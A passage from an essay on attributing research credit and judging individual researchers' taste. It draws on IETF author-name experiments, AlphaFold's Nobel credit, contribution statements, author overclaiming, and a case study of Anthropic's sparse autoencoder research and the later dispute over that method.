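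Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, found a larger accident of this kind at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer body that develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone could submit a draft, and staff announced each one by email. Between 2000 and 2003, when submissions piled up, staff often replaced some of the authors' names with "et al." Sometimes this hid the name of a prominent person. Simcoe and Waguespack counted people as prominent if they had chaired a working group, a role like a journal editor's.

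Drafts from busy periods might also have been worse, so simply comparing drafts with and without "et al." would mislead. Simcoe and Waguespack compared how much publication rates fell when "et al." hid a chair's name with how much they fell when it hid only less prominent names. Among 3,719 drafts from individuals, the publication rate was 5.5% for those without a visible chair and 10 percentage points higher for those with one. Hiding the chair's name removed 6.6 points of that advantage, about two thirds. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, raises the estimate to as much as three quarters.

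The effect is striking because anyone could open the draft and read the full author list on its front page. But it comes from only 127 drafts in which a chair's name was hidden, and it disappeared when Simcoe and Waguespack also accounted for the authors' earlier publications. Hiding the name of someone with a long publication record still reduced a draft's chances, so readers may have been responding to past work more than to the title of chair.

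Drafts with a visible chair also came up on more of the organisation's mailing lists, which may have helped their authors improve them. So a well-known name can affect both how a project turns out and who gets credit for it. That makes a famous researcher's record look better than their judgment alone would have made it.

Names made no measurable difference to another 1,326 drafts that came through working groups. The groups had often commissioned these drafts, about 47% of them were published, and people read them more carefully. A funder can't hide the names on published papers very effectively, but it can shorten its list of candidates and read their work closely, which should reduce the influence of reputation.

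### AlphaFold

These methods can divide credit for the same result very differently, as they do for AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) lists 34 authors, with John Jumper first and Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, last. A note under the author list names 19 of them, including both men, as equal contributors. Equal counting gives every author 2.9% of the credit. Harmonic counting gives 24% to Jumper, 12% to the second author, Richard Evans, and 0.7% to Hassabis.

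Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the other half went to David Baker, who designs new proteins. Since at most three people can share a Nobel Prize, choosing these three excluded AlphaFold's other 32 authors.

In *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) officially recognized Hassabis and Jumper "for protein structure prediction" and credited them with developing a model that solved a 50-year-old problem. ChemistryViews' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024 has been awarded to* describes their roles in more detail. Jumper had worked on simulating proteins and joined DeepMind with ideas for improving the first AlphaFold, and he and Hassabis then led the redesign. These reasons are closer to attribution than any counting formula because they concern ideas and leadership.

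The choice was also expected. Sosnick (2023), in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper*, reports that the two had already received the Lasker Award, a major prize in medical research, and describes them as running the team. The Nobel is therefore not fully independent confirmation of their roles. It will probably also affect later citations, since Shen and Barabási found that most laureates' shares of credit rose relative to their co-authors' after the prize.

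AlphaFold 2 is hard to divide into separate contributions. In his Nobel lecture, Jumper (2024) asked which parts of the system had mattered and answered, "All of it". He then listed nine more ideas that he had no time to explain. Jumper and colleagues describe two ways of updating the model's estimates of how parts of a protein relate to each other. Either one alone produced highly accurate structures, and the two together did better. Whoever thought of one of them would therefore seem to have made little counterfactual difference, because the other could have taken its place.

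Some of the larger decisions are easier to identify. According to the Nordic Life Science article *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper*, the team abandoned the first version's type of neural network, adopted one based on the transformer (the design behind modern language models), and had the system produce atom positions directly. Leading the redesign could mean making all three choices, or recognising that somebody else had made them well.

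## What contribution statements record and what they leave out

A contribution statement is a short passage, usually at the end of a paper or in a footnote, in which the authors describe what each of them did. Formulas for dividing credit use clues available to outsiders, but the authors ought to know who made the key decisions, so a funder might hope to find that information in the statement.

### How authors write them

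At many journals, authors describe their contributions when they submit a manuscript. Patterson and Cohen (2007), in *"Simple Rules for Editors"?*, describe this process at PLoS, a publisher of open-access journals. The corresponding author, who deals with the journal on the team's behalf, was responsible for getting the contributions right. One PLoS journal also emailed every author to confirm their own part, and waited for all of them to reply before making a final decision on the paper. The aim was to check that every listed author could justify being listed and to catch conflicts of interest.

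That is a much easier test than a funder's. "Designed the study" is enough to justify authorship, so authors have little reason to add that they rejected two other designs first. *Why do you think you should be the author on this manuscript?* analyzed answers to that question at a general medical journal and found that a few authors wrote only "Yes", and almost a third of respondents did not write even part of a sentence. The analysis suggests that authors saw the question as one more item on a submission checklist.

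### The CRediT taxonomy

Many publishers now use a standard list of roles called CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy. It became an American national standard in 2022, according to the *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)* page from NISO, the US standards body for publishing and libraries. The 14 roles are conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. One person can have several roles, and several people can share one. Authors can mark each contribution as lead, equal or supporting, according to the metadata organisation Dublin Core.

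None of the roles is called judgment. The closest is conceptualization, which NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* define as "Ideas, formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims". But the five choices in the deception detector project could fall under at least seven roles, or under none:

| Choice | Where it might appear | Who else could have the same role |
|---|---|---|
| Working on deception at all | Conceptualization | Anyone who contributed an idea |
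| Reading the model's internal activity instead of its text | Conceptualization or methodology | Anyone who helped develop the method |
| Granting the computing time | Resources | Whoever set up the computers |
| Throwing out the early data | Validation, data curation or nowhere | Whoever cleaned the data |
| Deciding whether the detector had really found deception | Formal analysis, supervision or nowhere | Whoever ran the statistics |

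A junior member persuaded the rest of the team to throw out the early data, and contribution statements have no role for persuading people. If the team lead had thrown out the data, the choice would probably count as supervision.

Conceptualization also covers both having ideas and choosing among them. Suppose one person suggests twelve projects, and a colleague sees that eleven are hopeless and the twelfth is excellent. Both contributed to conceptualization, but a funder would probably learn more about taste from the colleague's choice. The label "lead" would show who did more of this work, but not what they chose.

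### What readers can learn from the roles

Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler compared author order with contribution statements on more than 12,000 articles and surveyed over 6,000 corresponding authors. Georgia Tech summarised the results in *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* (2017). Respondents found the statements helpful for learning what skills each person brought to a project, but still used author order to judge who had done most of the work and deserved most of the credit. Only a minority found the statements more useful than author order.

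The preference for author order is understandable, because the statements described kinds of work but gave little information about how much effort each author had made, especially when several authors shared a role. They also gave little information about how much a contribution had mattered to the project. Sauermann and Haeussler suggest that this may explain why some teams give the prominent positions in the author list to people who ran experiments and others to people who supplied ideas. Haeussler added, in a University of Passau announcement, that author order seems to reflect some of the value of a contribution that the statements miss. However, using author order to guess who did what becomes more error-prone as teams get larger.

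More detailed forms might help. Of ten prominent journals, only two offered a standard template for the statement, and only one required authors to specify levels of contribution. Some researchers in the survey wanted more detail, while others worried that requiring it would damage collaboration. They may be right, since having to record who was right in every dispute would probably make a team argue more.

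Researchers have also tried to infer who led a team from the verbs in these statements. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, collected 89,575 statements from *PNAS*, *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE*. They took the 25 most common activities and looked at which ones tended to belong to the same author. The activities formed three groups:

| Group | Activities |
|---|---|
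| Lead | conceive, design, lead, supervise, coordinate, interpret, write |
| Direct support | help, assist, prepare, develop, collect, generate, purify, carry, do, perform, conduct, analyze |
| Indirect support | participate, provide, contribute, comment, discuss, edit |

A paper's L ratio is the share of its authors with at least one lead activity. If two of five authors conceived the study, supervised it or wrote the paper, the L ratio is 0.4, which is about the average in all four journals. So on a typical five-person team, this method would narrow the candidates for a key decision to two.

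However, someone else may have made the decision. If the statement lists the junior member who spotted the flaw in the deception detector as having analysed data and discussed results, the method classifies that person as support, while a colleague who wrote the introduction counts as a lead. *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of scientific teams in East Asia, uses the same broad definition of a lead but mentions a stricter one, which counts only authors who "conceived and designed the experiments". This excludes people who only wrote, but it would also exclude the junior member.

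Xu and colleagues checked that lead authors differed from the others in ways that don't depend on the statements. Lead authors were 10% to 20% more likely than average to introduce references, direct topics, be first author or handle correspondence. These differences, though not large, make it plausible that the categories are meaningful.

Xu and colleagues then trained a model to predict the roles on 16.4 million papers without statements, using clues such as the authors' career ages and earlier publications. Of the people the model labelled as leads, 79% were leads according to the statements, and the model identified 79% of all the leads. Its estimates of the L ratio correlated at 0.66 with the ratios from the statements. That is good enough to study trends across millions of papers, but a funder who used the model to assess one researcher would add its errors to those of the statements.

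On these estimates, the proportion of teams with an L ratio below 0.5 rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. Teams with higher ratios produced more novel papers, which received fewer citations in their first ten years but more after twenty. The pattern held when the same researchers moved between teams, although Xu and colleagues say the causes remain unclear. This is slightly awkward for funders, because the teams most likely to produce novel work are also the ones where the method leaves the most people who could have made the key decision.

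Xu and colleagues' own statement, for example, credits all three authors with designing the research, performing it and writing the paper, and only Xu with analysing the data. Their L ratio is therefore 1, and a reader can't tell who had the idea for the ratio.

### Overclaiming

People tend to overestimate their share of joint work, so we can't simply assume, as we have so far, that authors remember correctly what they did. In *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias*, Herz, Dan and colleagues (2020) found that most authors overestimate their contribution, whatever their position in the author list.

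People can overstate their contributions without being dishonest. *The individual and the team in collaborative science* (Herschlag, 2020), a reply to Herz and colleagues, compares co-authors to roommates. Someone who cleans up after a roommate knows exactly how long it took, but may not notice when the roommate cleans up after them.

If that is the cause, the problem should be worse in larger groups, where there are more contributions to overlook. *Many hands make overlooked work*, by Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, reports this pattern among academic authors and business students. Medical Xpress (2016) describes an experiment in which 699 business students estimated how much of their study group's work they had done. The students had no reward for exaggerating, but in groups of eight or more, their estimates added up to over 140%.

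*Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) analyses the largest set of contribution estimates for research papers, 46,910 in all. The estimates come from applicants to two Canadian fellowship programmes, one for doctoral students and one for postdoctoral researchers. Applicants had to state what percentage of the work they had contributed to each of their publications. Their co-authors were unlikely ever to see the answers.

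On papers with two authors, first-author applicants claimed 79% of the work on average and second-author applicants claimed 49%, a total of 128%. On papers with three authors, the averages were 77%, 41% and 37%, a total of 155%. The averages for each author position come from different papers, because the programmes did not ask the applicants' co-authors. All the estimates come from early-career researchers who were trying to win a fellowship.

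The claims are still evidence that author order often reflects the amount of work. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre scaled the three-author averages down to total 100% and got 50%, 26% and 24%, fairly close to the 55%, 27% and 18% that harmonic counting would give. Across all the joint papers, harmonic counting had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the claims, compared with 0.40 for equal counting. But the form asked about work, so someone who spent a year running experiments for a problem a colleague had chosen could honestly have claimed most of the paper.

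### Why agreement doesn't remove the error

A statement that all the authors have approved might be more accurate than their separate claims. If they have to agree on the shares, the total can't exceed 100%, but the individual shares can still be wrong.

Suppose A, B and C did 50%, 30% and 20% of the work. A and B each claim 60%, and C claims 30%. The claims add up to 150%, so the three agree to reduce them all by a third, which gives 40%, 40% and 20%. Now A and B look equal, because B exaggerated more than A did.

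With CRediT roles, authors don't need to compromise over who had the main idea. If A and B each believe it was theirs, both can be listed under conceptualization. Everyone can accept the statement, but readers can't tell from it that there was a disagreement.

Agreement is strong evidence only if the authors know separately what happened. Suppose the junior member of the deception team explains the flaw to the lead in private, and the lead announces the next day that the team will start again. The other four members might sincerely remember this as the lead's decision and, if asked, give matching answers based on the same announcement. The junior member knows better, but may not want to contradict the lead, whose recommendation they will need for their next job.

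Emailing each author to confirm the contribution statement does not solve this. It can reveal that someone didn't do what the statement credits them with, but an author has no special knowledge of decisions they didn't witness.

### The Transformer note

AI researchers sometimes write contribution statements in free text, which can be more informative than a list of roles. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, has a well-known example in a note on its first page. At the time, most of the best translation systems used recurrent neural networks, which process a text one position at a time. The Transformer instead uses self-attention, which relates all positions in the text to each other directly.

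The note describes all eight authors as equal contributors and their order as random. It then describes what each of them did:

| Author | Contribution | Decision or labour |
|---|---|---|
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea | Decision |
| Noam Shazeer | Proposed three parts of the design and worked on nearly every detail | Both |
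| Ashish Vaswani, with Illia Polosukhin | Designed and built the first Transformer models; Vaswani also worked on every aspect of the project | Both |
| Niki Parmar | Designed, built, tuned and evaluated many variants | Mostly labour |
| Llion Jones | Tried new variants and was responsible for the first codebase, efficient inference and visualizations | Mostly labour |
| Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez | Designed and built much of a new codebase, which improved results and sped up the research | Mostly labour |

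Uszkoreit's entry is unusually close to attribution, because it names both the choice and what the field was doing instead. Author order would have hidden this. The order is random and he is fourth, so harmonic counting would give him 9% of the credit and Vaswani, who is first, 37%. CRediT might list both Uszkoreit and Shazeer under conceptualization, without showing that Uszkoreit proposed the basic change and Shazeer proposed particular parts.

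The last column is partly interpretation. Replacing a codebase in the middle of a project takes a lot of work, and Vaswani and colleagues credit the new one with "massively accelerating our research", so replacing it may have been one of the project's key decisions. The note records who did the work but not who made that decision.

The note also doesn't show how much each proposal mattered. One of Shazeer's three was a way of representing each word's position without learned parameters. Vaswani and colleagues also tried learned representations and got almost the same results. They kept the version without learned parameters because it might cope better with texts longer than those used in training. That may have been a good choice, but we know from the experiments that it did little for the paper's results.

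### A detailed statement from 2026

The Transformer note is one short paragraph. A much longer statement appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding concepts that a language model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. Its 16 authors argue that these concepts play a role similar to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain what people can consciously report.

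The statement separates the start of the project from the later experiments, tools and writing. These are some of the entries:

| People | Contribution | Decision or labour |
|---|---|---|
| Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey | Conceived the method and its connection to conscious access | Decision |
| Lindsey and Nicholas Sofroniew | Proposed experiments based on global workspace theory | Decision |
| Gurnee | Led the method's later development and ran early experiments on reasoning | Both |
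| Mateusz Piotrowski and Gurnee | Built the first implementation | Labour |
| Adam Pearce and Gurnee | Built the interactive visualizations | Labour |
| Ben Thompson and David Abrahams | Trained other interpretability tools for several experiments | Labour |
| Joshua Batson, Isaac Kauvar and Emmanuel Ameisen | Gave regular feedback | Unclear |
| Lindsey | Supervised the project | Unclear |

The statement narrows the candidates for who chose the method from 16 to two. With the invented probabilities used earlier, one success would raise the funder's estimate for each candidate from 20% to about 21% if there were 16 candidates, and to 31% if there were two. The statement therefore helps, but it doesn't separate Gurnee from Lindsey, who may have had the idea together.

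The unclear entries could also hide important judgment. "Regular feedback" might mean correcting typos or persuading the team to abandon an experiment that would have wasted two months. Supervision could mean choosing the project's direction or just making sure people met their deadlines.

A shorter list of roles would leave even more unclear. If a report on a large AI model listed its 300 contributors only under headings such as "training" and "evaluation", a funder could learn which part of the system someone had worked on, but not whether a person under "training" had chosen the training method or kept the computers running. Marking some contributors as leads would help, but a lead may be responsible for dozens of decisions that other people made.

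Even a detailed statement usually covers only the authors. Gurnee and colleagues thank Kelley Rivoire and Chris Olah in the acknowledgements for "organizational leadership", which may or may not include deciding that the project deserved people and computing time. They also thank 23 outside researchers and other colleagues for feedback on earlier versions, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. In their commentary on the paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache write that they had several rounds of discussion with Lindsey in May and June 2026, while the report was still changing "partly in response to our queries". They also marked the parts of their commentary about findings that came after their first draft. Some of the judgment about what to investigate may therefore have come from two people who are not listed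 as authors.

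## One alignment paper read for its decisions: "Towards Monosemanticity"

Anthropic's interpretability team also wrote an unusually detailed contribution statement for an earlier paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which covers failed experiments as well as successful ones. Some of the researchers working on the same method elsewhere described how they came to it, so we can compare the statement with their accounts. Later research gives some evidence about whether the paper's main choice was good.

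A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. To separate the concepts, they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of 512 neurons as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Training minimises

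‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x is the neurons' activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. A higher λ pushes the autoencoder to use fewer features. Bricken and colleagues argue that a typical feature has a meaning people can recognise, such as text in Arabic script.

### Decisions with a name attached

The paper has 24 authors, and asterisks mark five of them as core contributors. The statement links these decisions and responsibilities to particular people:

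| Decision or responsibility | People named | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Using sparse autoencoders | Trenton Bricken, who "initially implemented and advocated for" them | Who had to agree, and where the idea came from |
| Turning away from models trained to have sparse activations | Brian Chen, whose counter-examples persuaded the team | Who proposed the experiments, and who ended that work |
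| Improving the algorithm and using far more data | Bricken and Adly Templeton | Which of them first suspected that scale mattered |
| Measuring success | Joshua Batson, Chris Olah, Templeton and Bricken | Whose opinion prevailed when the measures were unclear |
| Leading the project | Tristan Hume, then Tom Henighan | Why Hume handed it over, and what each decided |
| Managing the team | Shan Carter | How much say Carter had over the research |
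| "General research guidance" | Olah | What Olah advised |

The word "advocated" suggests that Bricken had to persuade other people, which a CRediT role would not have shown.

Sparse autoencoders are a simple form of dictionary learning, a family of methods for finding features like these. Bricken and colleagues tried several older methods first. They preferred autoencoders partly because they can handle very large datasets, and partly because the older methods might be "too strong", finding features in the activity that the model itself could not use. Choosing a weaker tool for that reason is a good example of research taste. But the paper presents the argument as the whole team's, so we don't know whether it was Bricken's.

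Chen's entry is closer to a full attribution. The team had hoped to train a model without superposition by making its neurons fire only rarely, which in many ways seemed the cleanest approach. Chen produced models whose neurons usually fired one at a time, and showed that individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

For example, suppose a text contains one of four equally common patterns, A, B, C or D, each with its own correct next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without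 superposition.

Harmonic counting would give Chen, the fourth author, 6.6% of the credit and would not show that he had changed the team's mind about a whole approach. Even here, other people may have contributed to the judgment. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chen and Olah together describe the example as the culmination of a series of thought experiments and real sparse models. Olah may have suggested some of those experiments, or may only have helped explain them.

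The entry for Bricken and Templeton describes both judgment and labour. In it, the other authors say they find it hard to convey how much work the two put into the algorithms and settings. Bricken and Templeton also showed that more data made the features "sharper", and the team eventually used 8 billion samples. The team never found a satisfactory numerical measure of success, so somebody had to look at the features and decide whether they were improving. Continuing to add data on that basis took judgment as well as effort, but we can't tell how to divide the credit for that judgment between Bricken and Templeton.

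### Decisions without one

The choice of problem came before this project. In 2022 the team published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which described three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, apply dictionary learning to models that do, or combine the two. At least five of the 24 authors on "Towards Monosemanticity", including Hume and Henighan, had worked on that earlier paper. Its first author, Nelson Elhage, is not among the 24. Olah could also be the one who chose the problem, since he was first author on a 2020 paper that discussed neurons with several meanings. A funder who wanted to find out would have to trace the problem through at least three papers with different author lists.

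Bricken and colleagues write that they explored all three approaches, but they don't say who decided to keep them all going. Hume, Henighan, Carter and Olah are all plausible candidates. That decision made the other two decisions possible. Chen could rule out sparse training only because somebody had let him spend a significant amount of time on it, and the team could change direction easily because others were already working on dictionary learning.

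The 2023 paper barely mentions another decision, which was to stop studying very simple networks that recognise handwritten digits. The team began with these networks, expecting them to be easier to understand than language models. According to Anthropic's 2024 account, they were harder than expected, and the team eventually went straight to language models. Dropping the problem that looked easier may have been one of the project's best decisions. The contribution statement mentions the digit networks only in an entry on early experiments, which names seven people and also covers other toy problems.

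It is also unclear who could have stopped the work. Anthropic (2024) counted 17 people on its interpretability team that April, in a field with perhaps 50 full-time positions. The project must have taken up much of the team's time, so somebody senior presumably had to approve it. Henighan and Carter may have had the authority to end it, but so may executives who are not listed as authors.

The best clue is the team's research priorities for 2024, which Olah, Carter, Jermyn, Batson and Henighan signed a few months later. Bricken, Templeton and Chen did not sign. This suggests that the five signers were setting the team's direction by then, but it is weak evidence about the earlier period, because the company had hired 10 of the 17 during 2023 and the paper itself may have changed who had influence.

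### The teams outside Anthropic

The idea of using sparse autoencoders for this purpose was public well before the paper. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial data from features they had chosen and found, to their slight surprise, that a simple autoencoder could recover those features. Their results on a real language model were inconclusive, but they published the report so that others could build on the work.

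Trenton Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey and his co-authors with focusing on this method while Anthropic was exploring it as one of several. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thank Bricken for comments on their report and cite an earlier paper by Bricken and others on how autoencoders learn sparse features. Bricken had also replicated their result on artificial data by June 2023, according to *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023). Bricken may have brought an outside idea into Anthropic or may already have had much the same idea, and these would be different achievements, though either could show good taste.

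The outside team, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, also hedged. They warned that extracting features this way might cost more than training the model, and said that building models without superposition looked increasingly attractive. Chen's experiments later counted against that alternative.

A second outside team, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, a month before Anthropic's paper. They applied the method to models with more layers than Anthropic's and found that the method's features were easier to interpret than those from several alternatives, although the advantage shrank in later layers. They used at most 50 million samples per autoencoder, and a training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Open Philanthropy funded one of the five authors, and the Long Term Future Fund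 funded another. So people with outside funding and modest equipment could make much the same choice as a team inside a leading lab.

But the two teams were not fully independent. Sharkey supervised the outside team and was last author on its paper. The outside team thanked Adam Jermyn, one of Anthropic's core contributors, for feedback on an earlier version, and Anthropic's authors thanked four of the outside team's five members. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), a member of the outside team says that both groups followed a report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, but that he does not know how directly it inspired Anthropic.

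The outside paper also shows how unreliable author order is as evidence. The September version lists Robert Huben fourth, after three authors marked as equal contributors, but the conference proceedings list him first (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Harmonic counting would therefore raise his share from 11% to 44% for essentially the same work.

In a later comment on the interim report, one of its authors, evidently Sharkey, guessed that without the report, progress on this research agenda would have come between 0.1 and 4 months later. The upper figure is 40 times the lower one, even though the author knew both the report and one of the teams that built on it.

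We can ask the same question about Bricken. If nobody at Anthropic had argued for sparse autoencoders early on, its researchers could still have read the interim report, and Jermyn was in touch with the second outside team. They would probably have taken up the method within a year or so. Bricken may therefore have sped up its discovery by as little as a few months. Bricken may have made more difference in showing that the method worked better with billions of samples, since Cunningham and colleagues used far fewer.

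Choosing a method that others would have tried anyway can still be good judgment, but if several people could see that it was promising, the choice is weaker evidence of rare taste. Chen's work may have been harder to replace, because Sharkey and his co-authors were still considering the approach it ruled out.

### The later dispute over sparse autoencoders

At first, the choice looked very good. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher the Anthropic team had invited to comment, trained his own autoencoder in 2023 and found that the core results seemed to replicate. In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. But in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a member of the outside team wrote that the design was almost identical to the one both teams had used eight months earlier. He also doubted that the method could find a specific feature named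 in advance.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that autoencoders got broadly similar quality scores on trained models and on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Good scores are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found concepts the model learned.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a more practical test: detecting harmful requests, including some disguised with tricks absent from the training examples. Their baseline, a linear probe (a simple classifier applied directly to the model's activity), was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier restricted to one autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. A classifier with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on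 unfamiliar requests. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them, though it had found them helpful for spotting flaws in its own data. Nanda, who had replicated the core results in 2023, was one of the authors.

The team also relied on other studies, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that simple methods could match several of the autoencoders' apparent successes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that promising results kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong alternative. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-authored that study, so it is not entirely independent evidence.

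Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed about what the DeepMind test showed. He argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not beat a linear probe, because the test depends on whether classifiers that use only a few concepts perform better on unfamiliar cases. He thought some of the negative results should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, not just of this method, and he criticised what he saw as "bad judgement" in the field's choice of practical tests. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the team had changed its mind because of several failed tests, known flaws in the method and a shortage of convincing successes, but agreed that the choice of tests could be much better.

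So the dispute is partly about taste. A funder who uses DeepMind's result to assess the judgment of people at Anthropic also relies on DeepMind's judgment about which test matters. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed, but he had always treated the autoencoders as a more modest tool for grouping patterns in a model's activity.

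The case for the ambitious version now looks even weaker. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with known features, as Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had done. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Their 2022 report had found almost complete recovery under good settings. The new result doesn't refute the old one, since the two sets of artificial data presumably differ, but it shows that an autoencoder can reproduce a model's activity well while missing most of the features behind it. Autoencoders have held up better in their more modest use, which is to suggest what a model might be doing so that researchers can check it in other ways.

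None of this makes the 2023 paper's main result false. Bricken and colleagues set out to show that the method could find interpretable features in a very small model, and took no position on whether models are made of such features. The method may have been the right choice for that project even if it was a poor direction for much of the field. The alternatives at the time were also weak, since sparse training had failed and older forms of dictionary learning had problems too.

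The disagreement still matters to a funder deciding whether to back a person. Suppose the funder knows that Bricken made the key decision. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the estimate that Bricken has good taste rises from 20% to 43% if the funder counts the project as a success, and falls to 16% if the funder counts it as a failure. A funder who finds the two equally plausible would end up at about 30%, roughly the same as for a clear success that either of two people might have been responsible for. Not knowing whether a choice was good can therefore weaken the evidence as much as not knowing who made the choice.

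### Which attributions the record supports

The best-supported attribution is that Chen's experiments changed the team's mind about training for sparse activations. The statement names him and describes what he did and what changed as a result, and anyone can check the central calculation. It also doesn't depend on whether sparse autoencoders turn out to be useful. The record also contains good evidence that Bricken argued for sparse autoencoders inside Anthropic and that he and Templeton made them work at a much larger scale.

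"Towards Monosemanticity" gives only weak support to the claim that Anthropic used the method because of Bricken's own insight, since Bricken was in contact with people who were already focusing on it. Sharkey and his co-authors have a strong claim to have drawn attention to the method, and the Anthropic team says so, but their effect on Anthropic's work is uncertain. Henighan's leadership and Olah's guidance probably shaped several important choices, though we can't connect either to a specific one.

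The record cannot show who chose the problem, kept three approaches going, gave up on the digit networks or could have ended the project. A researcher with a personal grant would have to make those decisions alone. The record also cannot show what the team would have done without any one member. A funder considering Chen would have good evidence that he can show when a promising approach won't work, but this paper offers almost no evidence about which problem he would choose next.

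## Estimating individual effects from people who work in many teams

Even detailed contribution statements omit who made many of the decisions. Another approach is to compare results across teams without tracing individual decisions. If projects tend to go better when a researcher is on them, regardless of who else takes part, that researcher is probably adding something. The estimated size of that addition is the researcher's individual effect.

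Team sports use a version of this idea called plus-minus, which rates players by how the score changes while they play. A defender who never scores can still earn a high rating. *Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) extends the idea to research papers and patents. In principle, the approach suits research taste quite well, because someone who talks colleagues out of bad experiments should improve the results of every team they join, even if nobody records what they said.

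### Solving for each person's effect

In the simplest version, each person adds a fixed amount to any team. Suppose A, B and C each write one paper with each of the others:

| Authors | Value of the paper |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 14 |
| B and C | 12 |

Each person is on two of the three papers, so the values add up to twice the sum of the three effects. That sum is therefore 18. B and C together contribute 12, which leaves 6 for A. In the same way, B's effect is 4 and C's is 8.

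Luck can distort these estimates. Suppose A and B's paper had scored 14 instead of 10 by luck. The same calculation then gives 8 for A and 6 each for B and C. C's estimate has fallen because of a paper C didn't work on, and B now looks as good as C. With more papers, the luck tends to average out.

Individual effects can be estimated only if people change teams. If A and B always publish together and their combined effect is 10, the split could be 6 and 4, 9 and 1, or any other pair that adds up to 10. Ten more joint papers would make the estimate of the total more precise but wouldn't show how to divide it. Adding a colleague to the team doesn't help either. If C's effect is 8 and all three together produce 18, A and B still add up to 10.

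Even when people change teams, we can't always separate their individual effects. Suppose four people work only in the pairs A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A, so that each has two partners. If we raised the effects of A and C by one and lower those of B and D by one, every pair's total would stay the same. A solo paper by any of the four would give us that person's effect, and we could then work out the other three from the pair totals.

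Bonhomme gives an example with five workers in which everyone's effect can be found, but some only indirectly. Workers 3 and 5 have each worked alone, which gives their effects directly. Worker 4 has worked with 3, worker 2 has worked with 4 and 5 together, and worker 1 has worked only with 2. Estimating worker 1's effect requires all five results, so the estimate includes the luck in each of them. If luck varies equally in all five, the estimate for worker 1 is about 2.2 times as noisy as the one for worker 3. A junior researcher with a single collaborator is in much the same position as worker 1.

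### When the weaker partner limits the result

The assumption that C adds 8 to every team is hard to believe if research involves complementarity. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), in *Decoding Teams*, use a more flexible formula for the citations that a team of n people can expect:

y = βₙ [(1/n) Σ aᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here aᵢ is person i's individual citation index. The formula reduces to aᵢ for a solo paper, so the index is the number of citations that person can expect for a paper written alone. βₙ measures the advantage of working in a team of n. If β₂ is 2, two people with the same index can expect twice as many citations for a joint paper as either could expect alone.

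The other parameter, ρ, determines what happens when the members are unequal. At 1, the formula uses the ordinary average of their indices. As ρ falls, the result moves towards the weaker member's index, and as it rises, towards the stronger member's. The table shows the expected citations for two pairs when β₂ is 2.05:

| ρ | What the formula uses | Indices of 2 and 20 | Indices of 2 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
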